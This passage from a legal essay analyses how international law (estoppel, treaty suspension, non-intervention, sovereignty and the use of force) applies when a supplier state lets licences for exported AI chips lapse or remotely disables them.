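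Estoppel could help Recipient more. This rule prevents a state from going back on a clear position that another state has relied on to its detriment. It helped Mauritius in an arbitration against the United Kingdom in 2015. In 1965, Mauritian leaders had agreed to the separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, then a British colony. In return, British ministers made several promises, including to return the islands when Britain no longer needed them for defence. British governments repeated the promises for decades after Mauritius became independent, and Mauritius relied on them. The tribunal held that Britain could no longer deny that the promises were binding.

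Bolivia failed with a similar argument in 2018. It claimed that Chile's many statements about negotiating Bolivian access to the Pacific had created a duty to negotiate. The International Court of Justice found that Chile had expressed willingness to talk without accepting an obligation, and that Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its own detriment. The Court also rejected Bolivia's claim that a legitimate expectation creates an obligation in general international law.

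A long series of renewals would therefore do little on its own to support a claim that Supplier must renew, because Supplier promised only another seven days each time. Recipient would have a much stronger claim if Supplier's ministers had assured it in writing every year that renewal was a formality, and if it had turned down chips without timers because of those assurances. That claim would rest on estoppel, an accepted rule that states seldom win with. Recipient would have to prove both the assurances and its reliance on them.

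### Electricity for Gaza

A duty to renew might also arise from dependence. Recipient needs a licence every week because of Supplier's timer, and it may seem unfair for a state to make another state dependent on it and then stop supplying what that state needs. International law has no general rule against this, but a decision of the Israeli Supreme Court comes close to one.

Israel withdrew its settlers and permanent ground forces from the Gaza Strip in 2005. After Hamas took control there in 2007, the Israeli government decided to reduce the electricity and fuel it supplied. Human rights organisations challenged the cuts in a case usually known as *Al-Bassiouni*, arguing that Gaza's hospitals and water pumps needed the supplies.

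The Court rejected the petition. It held that Israel no longer had a general duty to look after the welfare of Gaza's residents (summarised in HaMoked, *Al Basyouni et al. v. The Prime Minister et al*, 2008). But Israel still had to let in enough to meet the population's essential humanitarian needs, and the Court accepted the government's assurance that it would do so (court president's judgment, Beinisch, *Ahmed v. Prime Minister*, 2008).

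Beinisch gave three grounds for this remaining duty: the armed conflict between Israel and Hamas, Israel's control of the border crossings, and the relationship created by years of Israeli military rule, which had left Gaza almost completely dependent on Israel for electricity. *The Law Applicable to Non-Occupied Gaza*, a scholarly comment on the case, also argues that this history of dependence and Israel's physical dominance were probably central to the Court's reasoning.

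Recipient could argue that Supplier made it dependent, much as Israel had made Gaza dependent. But Gaza's residents had not chosen to rely on Israeli power lines, and Israel controlled the crossings through which other supplies could arrive. Recipient is a state at peace that bought the chips knowing about the timer. Beinisch was also applying rules that protect civilians in war, and the judgment of one country's court does not bind other countries. The Court's premise that Israel no longer occupied Gaza is disputed. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel still had obligations under the law of occupation, in proportion to its control there.

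Dependence is therefore Recipient's weakest argument for a duty to renew. Even if a court extended a duty based on dependence to peacetime, the duty would probably cover only essential needs, as it did in Gaza. If 200 of Recipient's 10,000 chips ran hospital and emergency systems, Supplier might have to keep those 200 working, at least until Recipient could replace them.

### Renewal "while in compliance"

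An agreement on AI would probably make renewal conditional. Suppose Supplier promises to renew Recipient's licences "while Recipient is in compliance" with a limit on the size of its training runs. Supplier's analysts come to believe that Recipient has exceeded the limit, and Supplier stops renewing the licences.

Supplier decides first, because it holds the key. Whether its decision is final depends on the wording, as it did with the security exceptions in the 1956 treaty and GATT. If the duty to renew applies while Recipient is "in compliance", a court or arbitrator with jurisdiction can check whether Recipient did in fact comply. If it applies "while Supplier considers Recipient to be in compliance", Supplier has much more discretion, though still not unlimited discretion. In a case decided in 2008, Djibouti complained that France had refused to hand over a judge's case file under a treaty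 that allowed refusal where a state "considers" that its essential interests are at risk. The International Court of Justice accepted that France had wide discretion but held that it had to use it in good faith. The court found a breach only because France had not given Djibouti its reasons, as the treaty separately required.

The wording matters most when Supplier has made an honest mistake. Suppose inspectors visit after four weeks and find that Recipient never exceeded the limit. Under the factual wording, Supplier has been in breach since its first refusal, because the International Law Commission's list of excuses does not include honest error. Supplier would owe compensation for the four idle weeks. At the prices in the earlier example, Recipient paid about $4.6 million for the use of its chips in that time, and it could also claim any lost profits it could prove. Under the "considers"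 wording, Supplier would probably owe nothing if it had acted in good faith on reasonable evidence.

If Recipient actually exceeded the limit, Supplier has no duty to renew, because the promise applied only while Recipient complied. Supplier does not have to show that the violation was serious, and it has to give warning only if the agreement requires it. When it declines to renew, Supplier is performing the treaty as written, not suspending it.

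The position is different if the two promises are separate, for example if one article requires Supplier to renew for five years and another requires Recipient to respect the limit. Recipient's violation then does not automatically end Supplier's duty. Supplier would have to suspend its own performance, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows only for a "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A training run ten times over the limit would very probably qualify, but a report filed two days late would not. For a minor breach, Supplier would have to rely on countermeasures and meet their conditions.

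If the agreement has many parties, Supplier usually cannot suspend it alone. Article 60 lets the other parties suspend it by unanimous agreement. A single party may act if the breach specially affects it, or if the treaty is the kind where one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of that kind, and an agreement to limit dangerous AI could well be similar.

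Suspension also takes time. Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. During those three months, each of Recipient's chips would need about thirteen more licences. Supplier could argue that a dangerous training run was urgent, but this would be hard to argue for an old violation that had already stopped.

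A state can also act too early. In the Danube dam dispute, Hungary ended the treaty in May 1992, on six days' notice, because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held that this was premature because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river in October.

The same problem arose over the Tarapur nuclear power station. India said that from 1993 it would be free to use the plutonium in the station's used fuel as it liked. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief written about nine years before 1993, argued that this already repudiated India's obligations, so the United States could have France suspend deliveries at once. That argument would be hard to defend if India was still obeying the agreement and just read it differently. Supplier could reasonably treat it as repudiation if Recipient announced that it would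 ignore the training limit next year. But if Recipient's lawyers only argued that the limit expired next year, Supplier would be safer to keep signing licences while it asked a tribunal to settle the question.

### Applying the rules to cases A and C

Case A as originally described includes no promise or treaty, so none of these rules helps Recipient. If Supplier had made a five-year treaty promise, the same refusal would be a breach unless Supplier could rely on a condition, Article 60 or another accepted excuse. A compliance condition fits case A well, because Supplier can check the facts each week before it signs.

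The condition is less useful in case C. If it governs only renewal, it allows Supplier to refuse the next licence but not to cancel the current one. If Supplier discovered a violation on day two, it would have to let the chips run until the end of day seven, unless the agreement also allowed early revocation or Supplier could justify revoking early as a suspension or countermeasure. The Tarapur agreement expressly allowed the United States to demand the return of equipment and fuel it had already delivered if India broke its promises and did not correct the problem.

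Without a treaty, Recipient could argue that the signed licence was a promise of seven days. The licence is specific, and Recipient may have relied on it by starting a six-day training run on day one. But an export official who signs a routine licence is probably not making a promise on behalf of the state under international law, unlike the French president in 1974. Estoppel would be a better argument for Recipient if Supplier had clearly assured it that a week, once granted, would not be cut short. If the terms of sale allowed revocation without notice, Recipient could not reasonably have relied on having the full week.

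If Supplier had a duty to license the chips for the full week, Recipient would have the same claim for the lost days whether Supplier had issued one week-long licence or seven one-day licences.

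## Coercion and the terms of renewal

Even if Supplier has no duty to renew the licences, it can break international law by what it demands in return for renewal. Suppose that on day five of the current licences, Supplier's foreign minister tells Recipient that they will be renewed only if Recipient changes its vote on a UN resolution. Recipient can object even without a treaty or a promise, because the ban on intervention protects every state.

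### What counts as intervention

The International Court of Justice set out the ban's two elements in its *Nicaragua* judgment. The pressure must concern a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and the pressure must be coercive. International law now touches nearly everything a government does, but a matter remains protected as long as the state has some discretion over it, which rules out acts such as genocide. States may choose who builds their phone networks, so the first element was present when the first Trump administration pressed allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their networks.

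The second element, coercion, is the more difficult one. The Court called it the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it, even when it rejected Nicaragua's complaint about economic pressure. Governments have since offered their own definitions, mostly in statements about cyber operations. The Netherlands defines coercion as compelling a state to act, or refrain from acting, in a way it would not otherwise choose, with the aim of changing its behaviour. Australia and New Zealand put more weight on depriving a state of control over matters that belong to it as a sovereign. The United Kingdom's attorney general has said that a disruptive cyber operation might be coercive even if nobody can identify anything specific that it forced the target to do.

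The Dutch government concedes that the definition of coercion is not fully settled. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) lists coercion among the points that states were still discussing. It also mentions plans for a 2027 third edition of the Tallinn Manual, an influential academic study of the subject.

### Extortion and control

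These definitions describe two ways of coercing a state. In extortion, one state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies gave Qatar thirteen demands, including closing the Al Jazeera television network and reducing its ties with Iran, and backed them by banning flights and disrupting trade. Extortion works by changing the target's calculations, so the target has to know about the threat.

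One state can coerce another through control, by taking a decision away from it, even without making a demand. For example, hackers who alter the vote count in a foreign election make no demand, and they are most likely to succeed if the victim never finds out. Funding rebels in another country is an older example.

Supplier's ultimatum about the UN vote looks like extortion, although Supplier threatens only to withhold renewal. The current edition of the Tallinn Manual defines coercion as an "affirmative act". Letting the licences lapse may be an omission, but the foreign minister's announcement of the condition is an affirmative act. If Recipient gave in on day six, it would get its licences on time and no chip would halt. There would be no lapse to classify, yet Supplier would have used the threat of one to change Recipient's foreign policy.

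Whether a threat counts as coercion should not depend on whether it works. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, pointed out that if coercion had to succeed, states that had made themselves resilient would lose the right to complain. Qatar held out until its neighbours gave up, and it would be strange if its resilience made their conduct lawful.

States put pressure on each other by withholding things the other wants. For years Greece blocked Macedonia's entry to NATO because it objected to the country's name, which is plainly a matter for the country itself. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this was coercion or hard bargaining. In 2011 the International Court of Justice held that Greece had broken a 1995 agreement by objecting to Macedonia's admission, but the case was about that agreement and did not settle whether the pressure was coercion.

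Suppose that in case B, Supplier sends the disable command without explanation. This is not extortion, because Supplier has made no demand for Recipient to give in to. It could be control if the chips were used to run the election commission's systems or determine who received welfare payments, and Supplier meant to stop that work. The argument would be much weaker if the chips ran a games company's chatbot, because the company would have lost the use of its property but Recipient's government could still decide everything it could decide before.

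A silent lapse might also be control if Supplier meant it to end Recipient's national AI programme. American restrictions on chip exports to China raise a similar question, since they are meant to hold back China's own chip industry. If those restrictions are coercion, much ordinary export control is unlawful, and exporting states are unlikely to accept a rule with that result. Recipient would have a somewhat better case than China, because it would be losing machines that already did government work, but it would still be asking a court to go further than courts have gone.

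Supplier's intention matters more for control than for extortion, where the demand makes the intention obvious. New Zealand and Germany both require intent. Suppose Supplier tries to disable some smuggled chips, mistypes their identity numbers and disables the election commission's chips instead. Under New Zealand's definition, this is not intervention, though it may break another rule. Some lawyers would look only at the effect, partly because a state can easily claim that the harm was an accident.

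The table shows how the two mechanisms and the two kinds of coercion combine.

| | Supplier makes a political demand | Supplier makes no demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier lets the licences lapse** | Possible extortion: "We will renew if you change your vote" | Usually no coercion, but possible control if Supplier means to stop a function of government |
| **Supplier sends a disable command** | Possible extortion: "We will restart the chips if you change your vote" | Possible control, but no coercion if Recipient asked Supplier to disable stolen chips |

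Whether Supplier acts or fails to act therefore does not determine whether its conduct is coercive. Under this rule, it would gain little by replacing its disable command with an expiring licence if it kept making the same demand. It would gain more by actually dropping the demand. A court could still infer an unspoken threat from the circumstances, for example if the licences stopped the day after a disputed vote and an ambassador hinted that another vote would help.

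### How much pressure is too much?

States bargain all the time, and a rule against every conditional offer or threat would ban most diplomacy. Lawyers have suggested several tests for distinguishing coercion from ordinary bargaining, and each gives a different result for case A.

The narrowest view limits coercion to force, threats of force, support for rebels and anything else that states have specifically agreed to include. A refusal to renew would then never be coercive, whatever Supplier demanded. This view is easy to apply, but it means the ban on intervention prohibits little that the ban on force does not already prohibit.

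On another view, a threat is coercive if carrying it out would violate the target's rights. Recipient would then have to show that Supplier owed it the licences under a treaty, a binding promise or trade law. The ban on intervention would still add to those obligations, because Supplier could break it merely by threatening to withhold licences it had promised.

On the broadest view, whether a threat is coercive depends on how severe the harm would be, even if the state making the threat is otherwise entitled to cause it. If the 10,000 chips ran most of Recipient's public services, Supplier might coerce Recipient by threatening not to renew, even if it had no duty to renew. The same threat would probably not be coercive if the chips were a small part of a large country's computing.

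A lawful refusal could become unlawful because of the demand attached to it, as happens in blackmail. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article by Kiener, gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes and recruiting people for trials are both legitimate, but using the first to obtain the second is not. The test in German criminal law is similarly whether a threat is reprehensible in relation to its aim. By analogy, Supplier's demand should be easier to defend the more closely it relates to the chips.

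International law has not clearly adopted the broadest view. Whether it should depends largely on an old dispute about economic pressure.

### The dispute over unilateral economic measures

In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration by consensus. It says that no state may use economic, political "or any other type of measures" to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The Declaration makes no exception for measures that withhold something, but it does not define coercion, and states have argued about the term's meaning ever since.

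Many developing countries regard unilateral economic measures as unlawful coercion. The UN General Assembly's *International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025), adopted that June by 116 votes to 51 with six abstentions, set aside 4 December to raise awareness of them. In November a committee of the Assembly adopted a text from the Group of 77 developing countries and China by 123 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions. The text's title describes such measures as "a means of political and economic coercion".

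Western governments mostly treat sanctions and export controls as ordinary foreign policy. The EU countries, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States voted against the June resolution, according to News On AIR's *UN General Assembly declares Dec 4 as international day against unilateral coercive* (2025). The European Union gave its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of all its member states, and Ukraine, Norway and several other countries aligned themselves with it.

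The votes help Recipient less than one might expect from the numbers, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. According to News On AIR, the June text also urges states to avoid measures that violate international law or the UN Charter, which leaves open whether a particular measure does.

State practice is also evidence of customary law, and many states use economic pressure. The United States has kept its embargo on Cuba for more than sixty years. China supports the resolutions, but it has frozen the Chinese assets of the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon for selling weapons to Taiwan. It often calls its sanctions countermeasures, which is consistent with its position at the UN, but they are still examples of economic pressure.

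A customary rule against all unilateral economic measures is therefore very hard to establish. There is better support for a rule against severe measures that a state uses to dictate choices another state is free to make, including from some governments that voted against the resolution.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The best evidence for this narrower rule is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It lets the EU respond when a foreign state uses, or threatens to use, a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. A "measure" means "any action or omission" attributable to the foreign state. If Recipient were an EU member, a conditional refusal to renew and a disable command would both count as measures.

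The preamble also says that such coercion is wrongful under international law when the pressure is serious enough and the foreign state is seeking something that falls within the target's sovereignty and that the target has no international obligation to do. The preamble does not require the trade measure to breach a trade agreement as well. This is close to the broadest view of coercion, and it comes from governments that have long resisted calling economic pressure unlawful.

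The regulation, however, does not treat all economic coercion as wrongful. Its working definition of coercion is wider than the description in the preamble. The EU may answer lawful coercion with lawful measures, but it may suspend its international obligations towards the other state only if the coercion was wrongful. The regulation is also EU legislation, so it cannot determine what other states must accept.

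The regulation would be slow to help the owner of an expiring licence. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a measure, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then has eight weeks to decide whether it is economic coercion. Recipient's chips would need about 25 new licences in that time. The Commission could start as soon as Supplier made the threat, but a seven-day head start would make little difference. The regulation would help Recipient mainly by deterring Supplier from making the demand.

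### A working chip or a chip with seven days left?

Supplier can also argue that it is making an offer and has threatened no one, because Recipient keeps its seven days of computing and can have seven more if it changes its vote.

Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, meaning what would or should have happened without it. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other side worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. The hard part is choosing the baseline, which here could be either a chip that keeps working or one that will stop working in seven days.

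Most of this discussion goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. Kiener explains that Nozick used two baselines, the normal course of events and the morally required one. They usually agree, as in a robbery, where the victim neither expects to be shot nor deserves it. To show how they can differ, Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer when compared with a normal day, because it is an improvement, but a threat when compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

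The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* summarises another of Nozick's cases, which is much closer to Supplier's. A drug dealer tells an addicted regular customer that he will stop selling to him unless the customer assaults someone. Nozick counted this as a threat because the customer normally gets his drugs without hurting anybody. A stranger who proposed the same bargain would be making an offer, since the customer had no reason to expect anything from him. After a hundred weekly renewals, Supplier looks like the regular dealer, and Recipient's baseline is a working chip.

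The university handout *Coercion* (2026) disputes Nozick's view of the dealer. If a shop has sold bread at the same price for a year and then raises it sharply, the customer has received a worse offer, and nobody would call it a threat. Supplier could likewise say that it has only changed its terms. But the bread customer can go to another shop, while Recipient's chips accept licences only from Supplier. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt once suggested that a coercive threat requires both this kind of dependence and an attempt to exploit it.

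A more serious problem with Nozick's rule is that it would hardly let a state attach a new condition to a regular supply without making a threat. In case A, Recipient expects renewal but Supplier may not owe it, so the two baselines differ, and Recipient will naturally prefer the one that gives it more licences. Any long-standing customer would have the same preference.

Alan Wertheimer, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* treats as the standard starting point, avoids this by asking whether the proposal would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. For the proposal to be coercive, they must also have no reasonable choice except to give in. By this test, an electricity company does not coerce customers when it threatens to cut them off for not paying their bills, and Supplier would not coerce Recipient by withholding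 a licence over an unpaid renewal fee. If Supplier has no duty to renew, Wertheimer's approach suggests that Recipient's baseline is a chip with seven days left on its licence. The proposal about the UN vote would then be an offer, though perhaps an ugly one.

David Zimmerman thought this puts too much weight on prior rights. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, he traced the wrong of coercion to the loss of freedom. In one of his examples, an employer offers a destitute person on an island work at starvation wages. It matters whether the employer merely found the person there or has been stopping anyone from building a boat. In the second case, Zimmerman compared the offer with the life the person could have had without the employer's interference, and concluded that an offer can be coercive.

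Recipient would say that Supplier is using the timer to prevent boats. Supplier would repeat that it would not have allowed the sale without a timer. That answer can be reasonable in case A but fails in case D.

None of these baselines is a rule of international law, and a court would probably look at the terms of sale rather than choose a baseline by name. If those terms list the only grounds for refusing renewal, a new political condition is a threat to take away a working chip. If they leave renewal to Supplier's discretion, the condition is closer to an offer.

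### Four demands

The content of the demand matters at least as much as the baseline. Suppose Supplier has no duty to renew, the terms of sale contain no provision on conditions, and losing the chips would seriously damage Recipient's economy.

Suppose Supplier will renew the licences only if Recipient admits the safety inspectors it is turning away in breach of an existing treaty. Prohibited intervention requires pressure on a matter that the target state is free to decide. Recipient has already bound itself to admit inspectors, so the demand is not prohibited intervention, however severe the pressure. This holds only if the demand stays within the treaty. For example, if the treaty lets Recipient choose the month of the inspection, the ban on intervention applies to a demand to admit inspectors tomorrow. Supplier must also comply with other rules, such as GATT's limits on export restrictions.

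**Accept new inspections.** Recipient is free to refuse foreign inspectors if it has never agreed to them, so this demand does concern a matter it can decide freely. But the demand relates to the chips, and a plausible reason for it is to prevent dangerous uses of AI. Under the EU's regulation, officials would consider whether the state making the demand has a "legitimate concern that is internationally recognised" and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Supplier would probably be safe if it asked only to count the chips and kept renewing for a few months during talks, but it would be in much more danger if it demanded access to every government laboratory within six days.

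A demand that Recipient change a vote at the UN is the clearest case of the four. A vote is a matter of foreign policy, which the International Court of Justice specifically mentioned, and is unrelated to how Recipient uses its chips. The EU's regulation expressly covers pressure over "an expression of a position". A state that took the narrowest view of coercion would still call the demand lawful, and Supplier could point out that governments often reward friendly states. On the broader view, Recipient has a strong claim, because Supplier is using control over Recipient's computers to decide how Recipient votes.

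Whether a demand to **change a domestic law** is coercive depends on the law. If a treaty requires Recipient to make chip smuggling a crime and it has not done so, Supplier is asking it to meet an existing obligation, although Recipient may still choose how to draft the law. If no treaty requires such a law, the demand resembles the one for new inspections, since Supplier has an obvious interest in where its chips end up. A demand that Recipient repeal a tax on Supplier's technology companies is closer to the one about the UN vote, because Recipient may tax foreign companies as it likes within its treaties and the tax does not make the chips more dangerous.

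## Sovereignty and the use of force

If Supplier makes no demand and does not want to stop any function of Recipient's government, Recipient will struggle to show coercion. It then needs a rule that Supplier breaks just by stopping the chips. Recipient could argue that Supplier violated its sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory, or that Supplier used force. Premise 5 depends mostly on the sovereignty argument, because the disable command, unlike a licence lapse, enters Recipient's territory.

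### Can a signal violate sovereignty?

A state may not send police into another country to seize a computer without that country's consent. Lawyers disagree about whether it also needs consent to access the computer remotely.

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the 2017 edition, forbids cyber operations "that violate the sovereignty of another State". Jensen, one of the manual's experts, explains in the article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that all the experts had to accept each rule, while the commentary records where they disagreed. The commentary on Rule 4 gives a simple example of a violation, in which an agent enters the country and plugs in a USB stick carrying malware. The experts agreed that a remote operation also violates sovereignty if the victim has to repair or replace physical parts. Some would have added operations that force the victim to reinstall an operating system. The group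 reached no agreement on operations that only make computers stop working temporarily.

They also thought that a state can violate another's sovereignty without damaging anything, by interfering with or taking over government functions such as running elections or enforcing the law.

The British government doubts that such a rule exists. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty contains a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. Gary Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, had argued much the same in 2017. On this view, sovereignty is the reason for the rules against force and intervention, but it is not itself a rule that a state can breach.

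Jensen took a third position, that what counts as a violation of sovereignty depends on the domain. An aircraft violates a country's sovereignty if it crosses the border without permission, but a satellite that photographs the same country from orbit does not. Jensen quotes a Pentagon explanation that states made the law of the air after seeing what bombers did in the First World War, whereas the first satellites looked harmless and nobody could stop them. In cyberspace, Jensen thought, state practice so far tolerated operations on foreign equipment that did not interfere with inherently governmental functions.

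Most governments that have published a position treat sovereignty as a rule, and Britain is in the small minority that does not. Those that do disagree about the threshold for a violation. France and the African Union set it lowest, at any unauthorised access.

### The command and the unsigned file

In case B, nothing breaks and Supplier could restart the chips, so Supplier will argue that this is the kind of temporary stoppage on which the Tallinn experts could not agree.

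Recipient has a good reply. Only Supplier can lift the lock, and if it never does, Recipient has to buy 10,000 new chips, just as it would if the command had burned them out. The experts did agree that causing a need to replace hardware counts as a violation, although they were probably thinking of broken parts. On this argument, it is hard to call a two-day stoppage a violation but much easier to call a two-year stoppage one.

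Recipient's better argument may be about law enforcement, because that argument does not depend on how long the chips are idle. If Supplier disables the chips because it believes Recipient has broken Supplier's export-control law, it is enforcing its own law on equipment in another country. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory without a rule permitting it.

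Supplier's defence to both arguments is that Recipient consented, since it knew about the disable command when it bought the chips. But consent covers only what Recipient accepted. If the terms of sale let Supplier disable stolen chips, they do not cover a command sent after a quarrel about fishing rights. If they let Supplier disable any chip at any time for any reason, Recipient has very little basis for complaint under this rule.

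A private company in Recipient that buys the chips can accept a kill switch in its own machines, but it cannot waive the state's rights. Supplier would still have to show that Recipient's government had agreed, perhaps by approving the imports after reading the technical documents.

In case A, no signal crosses the border to stop the chips. The closest everyday comparison is a government declining to renew the passport of a citizen living abroad. The citizen may be unable to travel as a result, but the host country would not normally call this an invasion of its territory. It would if the government sent agents to take the passport from the citizen's desk.

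A lapsed chip licence differs from an expired passport because the timer is Supplier's code, running on Recipient's soil, and it halts the chips. Recipient could argue that the whole licensing system is one long cyber operation, of which the unsigned file is only the last part. This wide view of the conduct has some force, because the idle chips need replacing in case A just as much as in case B. But Recipient bought the chips with the code already on them and knew what it would do, so it is difficult to call the code an intrusion. I would expect even a court that took the French view to find no violation if the timer was disclosed.

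### Timers that nobody mentioned

In case D, the timer arrived in an update that Recipient's staff installed as routine maintenance, without knowing what it contained.

A chip that stops working when its licence lapses is close to a logic bomb, which is code planted in a computer to do damage at a set time or when some condition is met. On 20 March 2013, malware began wiping computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters at about two in the afternoon, because the attackers had set it to start then. South Korea blamed North Korea. The attackers may have done nothing that afternoon, but nobody would call the attack an omission, because they had already acted by planting the code.

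Supplier could point out that the timer in case D erases no data, that a licence restarts the chips, and that for months Supplier sent the licences that kept the chips running. The damage is therefore smaller, but Recipient's complaint about the update remains unanswered.

The fact that Recipient's own staff installed the code does little to help Supplier's legal position. The staff agreed to an update but did not agree to a timer, and the International Law Commission accepts that fraud can invalidate a state's consent. If Supplier had sent an engineer to Recipient's data centre with the same code on a USB stick, the case would closely resemble the Tallinn Manual's example of a clear violation of sovereignty.

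The result is less certain because the code arrived by download. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a worked example from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, has similar facts. A state's intelligence service hides remote-control equipment in computers on their way to a foreign electricity company. Relations between the two countries later worsen, and tens of thousands of households lose power, in some places for days, but nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. *Scenario 03* calls it "controversial" whether this violates sovereignty, because the effects are reversible and not physical. Some lawyers would find a violation because the government has to send out emergency crews and generators, which leaves it less free to run its own affairs.

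Recipient's claim in case D is stronger than the electricity company's in one respect, because the company's technicians could restart the grid by hand, while Recipient's technicians could not restart any chips without Supplier. It is weaker in another respect, because a blackout in people's homes usually troubles a government more than an idle data centre does.

#### The UN norm on hidden functions

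In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy, and should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions".

Case D is clearly what the norm is meant to prevent. Case A falls outside it because the timer, though it may be harmful to Recipient, was never hidden. However, the norm does not make case D unlawful. The experts were asked to propose voluntary norms, and they wrote "should" rather than "must", as CCDCOE points out about another item on the same list. The norm is more useful as evidence about consent. If states have told one another that buyers should be able to trust what they are sold, Supplier cannot reasonably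 claim that Recipient accepted hidden timers by failing to rule them out.

#### China and Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks and hand over documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote control, Fortune (2025) reported.

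The regulator's statement named no expert and gave no technical evidence, and the lack of a working hardware off-switch as late as April 2026 fits Nvidia's account better. The episode is weak evidence of international law, because China questioned a company under three of its own statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and did not accuse the United States of violating its sovereignty.

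The H20 case shows how a state can use disclosure to protect itself. Before buying more chips, China asked Nvidia whether they could be shut down remotely, and Nvidia publicly said they could not. If a shutdown function later turned up in an H20, nobody could say that China had accepted it. A supplier of chips with expiring licences could not truthfully give the same answer, but it could disclose the expiry, and the buyer could then refuse the chips, ask for longer licences or pay less.

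Nvidia's chief security officer went further the following week and wrote that chips should have no kill switches at all. He rejected the comparison with features that let people wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those. Recipient could fairly make the same objection to case A. Disclosing the timer removes Recipient's complaint about secrecy, but Supplier still controls the chips.

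The table sets out how the three main views of sovereignty apply.

| View of sovereignty | Case A: disclosed timer, no renewal | Case B: disable command | Case D: hidden timer, no renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access violates it (France, African Union) | No violation, because Recipient accepted the timer | Violation, unless the terms Recipient accepted cover the command | Violation as soon as the update installs the timer |
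| It depends on the damage or on interference with government (Tallinn experts) | Probably no violation | Violation if the loss of function is serious enough, or if Supplier is enforcing its own law | Probably a violation once the chips halt for long enough |
| No separate rule exists (United Kingdom) | No violation | No violation | No violation |

If the British view in the last row is right, a command that is neither coercive nor forcible breaches no sovereignty rule, and premise 5 of Supplier's argument loses its main support. A government that takes this view therefore has little legal reason to prefer expiring licences. Expiring licences are most useful to a supplier that accepts a strict rule on sovereignty and wants to comply with it.

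### Why an embargo is not force

The ban on force is much less open to dispute than the rule on sovereignty, but it is narrower. Recipient may have lost most of the value of a $300 million purchase, but on the usual reading of Article 2(4), a financial loss of any size is not force.

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed adding "the threat or use of economic measures" to the UN Charter's ban on force, and the drafting committee refused. Pobjie (2024), in *Elements of 'Use of Force'*, a chapter of the book *Prohibited Force*, describes how the argument resumed in the 1960s, while a UN committee was drafting the Friendly Relations Declaration. Many newly independent states, which had not been at San Francisco, wanted "force" to include economic pressure. They said such pressure could be more dangerous to a developing country than weapons. They also argued that the 1945 committee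 had rejected Brazil's amendment because it thought "force" was already broad enough to cover economic measures. Their opponents replied that Brazil would hardly have proposed the amendment if the text had already covered such measures.

The declaration did not settle whether Article 2(4) covers economic pressure. Pobjie concludes from the drafters' decision that it does not, and nearly all scholars now share this view.

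The best reason for not counting economic pressure as force concerns self-defence. A state that suffers an armed attack may use force to defend itself. If economic pressure were force, a severe enough embargo might count as an armed attack, and Recipient could claim a right to bomb the office in Supplier that had stopped signing licence files. Even some of the states that wanted the broader definition worried about this.

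### Scale and effects

A disable command is not an embargo, so the exclusion of economic measures does not settle case B. Most governments would ask whether the command's "scale and effects" are comparable to those of an ordinary military operation. The International Court of Justice used that phrase in *Nicaragua* to identify armed attacks, and governments have adopted it to decide when a cyber operation is a use of force.

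The national statements collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force* show that governments largely agree that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, death, injury or physical damage. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway's controls so that trains collide. Governments are less sure about operations that only stop things from working. Ireland would include some that significantly impair critical infrastructure. France does not rule them out, and would consider who was behind the operation, how far it intruded and what it targeted. Italy calls the question controversial but sees a case for including them, since a state can now interrupt essential services without physical damage.

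States have been more cautious in practice than these statements suggest. Brazil observed in 2021 that, as was generally understood, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on the use of force, and CCDCOE found no victim of a non-destructive operation that had called it a use of force by 2022. If Recipient's chips were training commercial models, stopping them by either method would not be a use of force.

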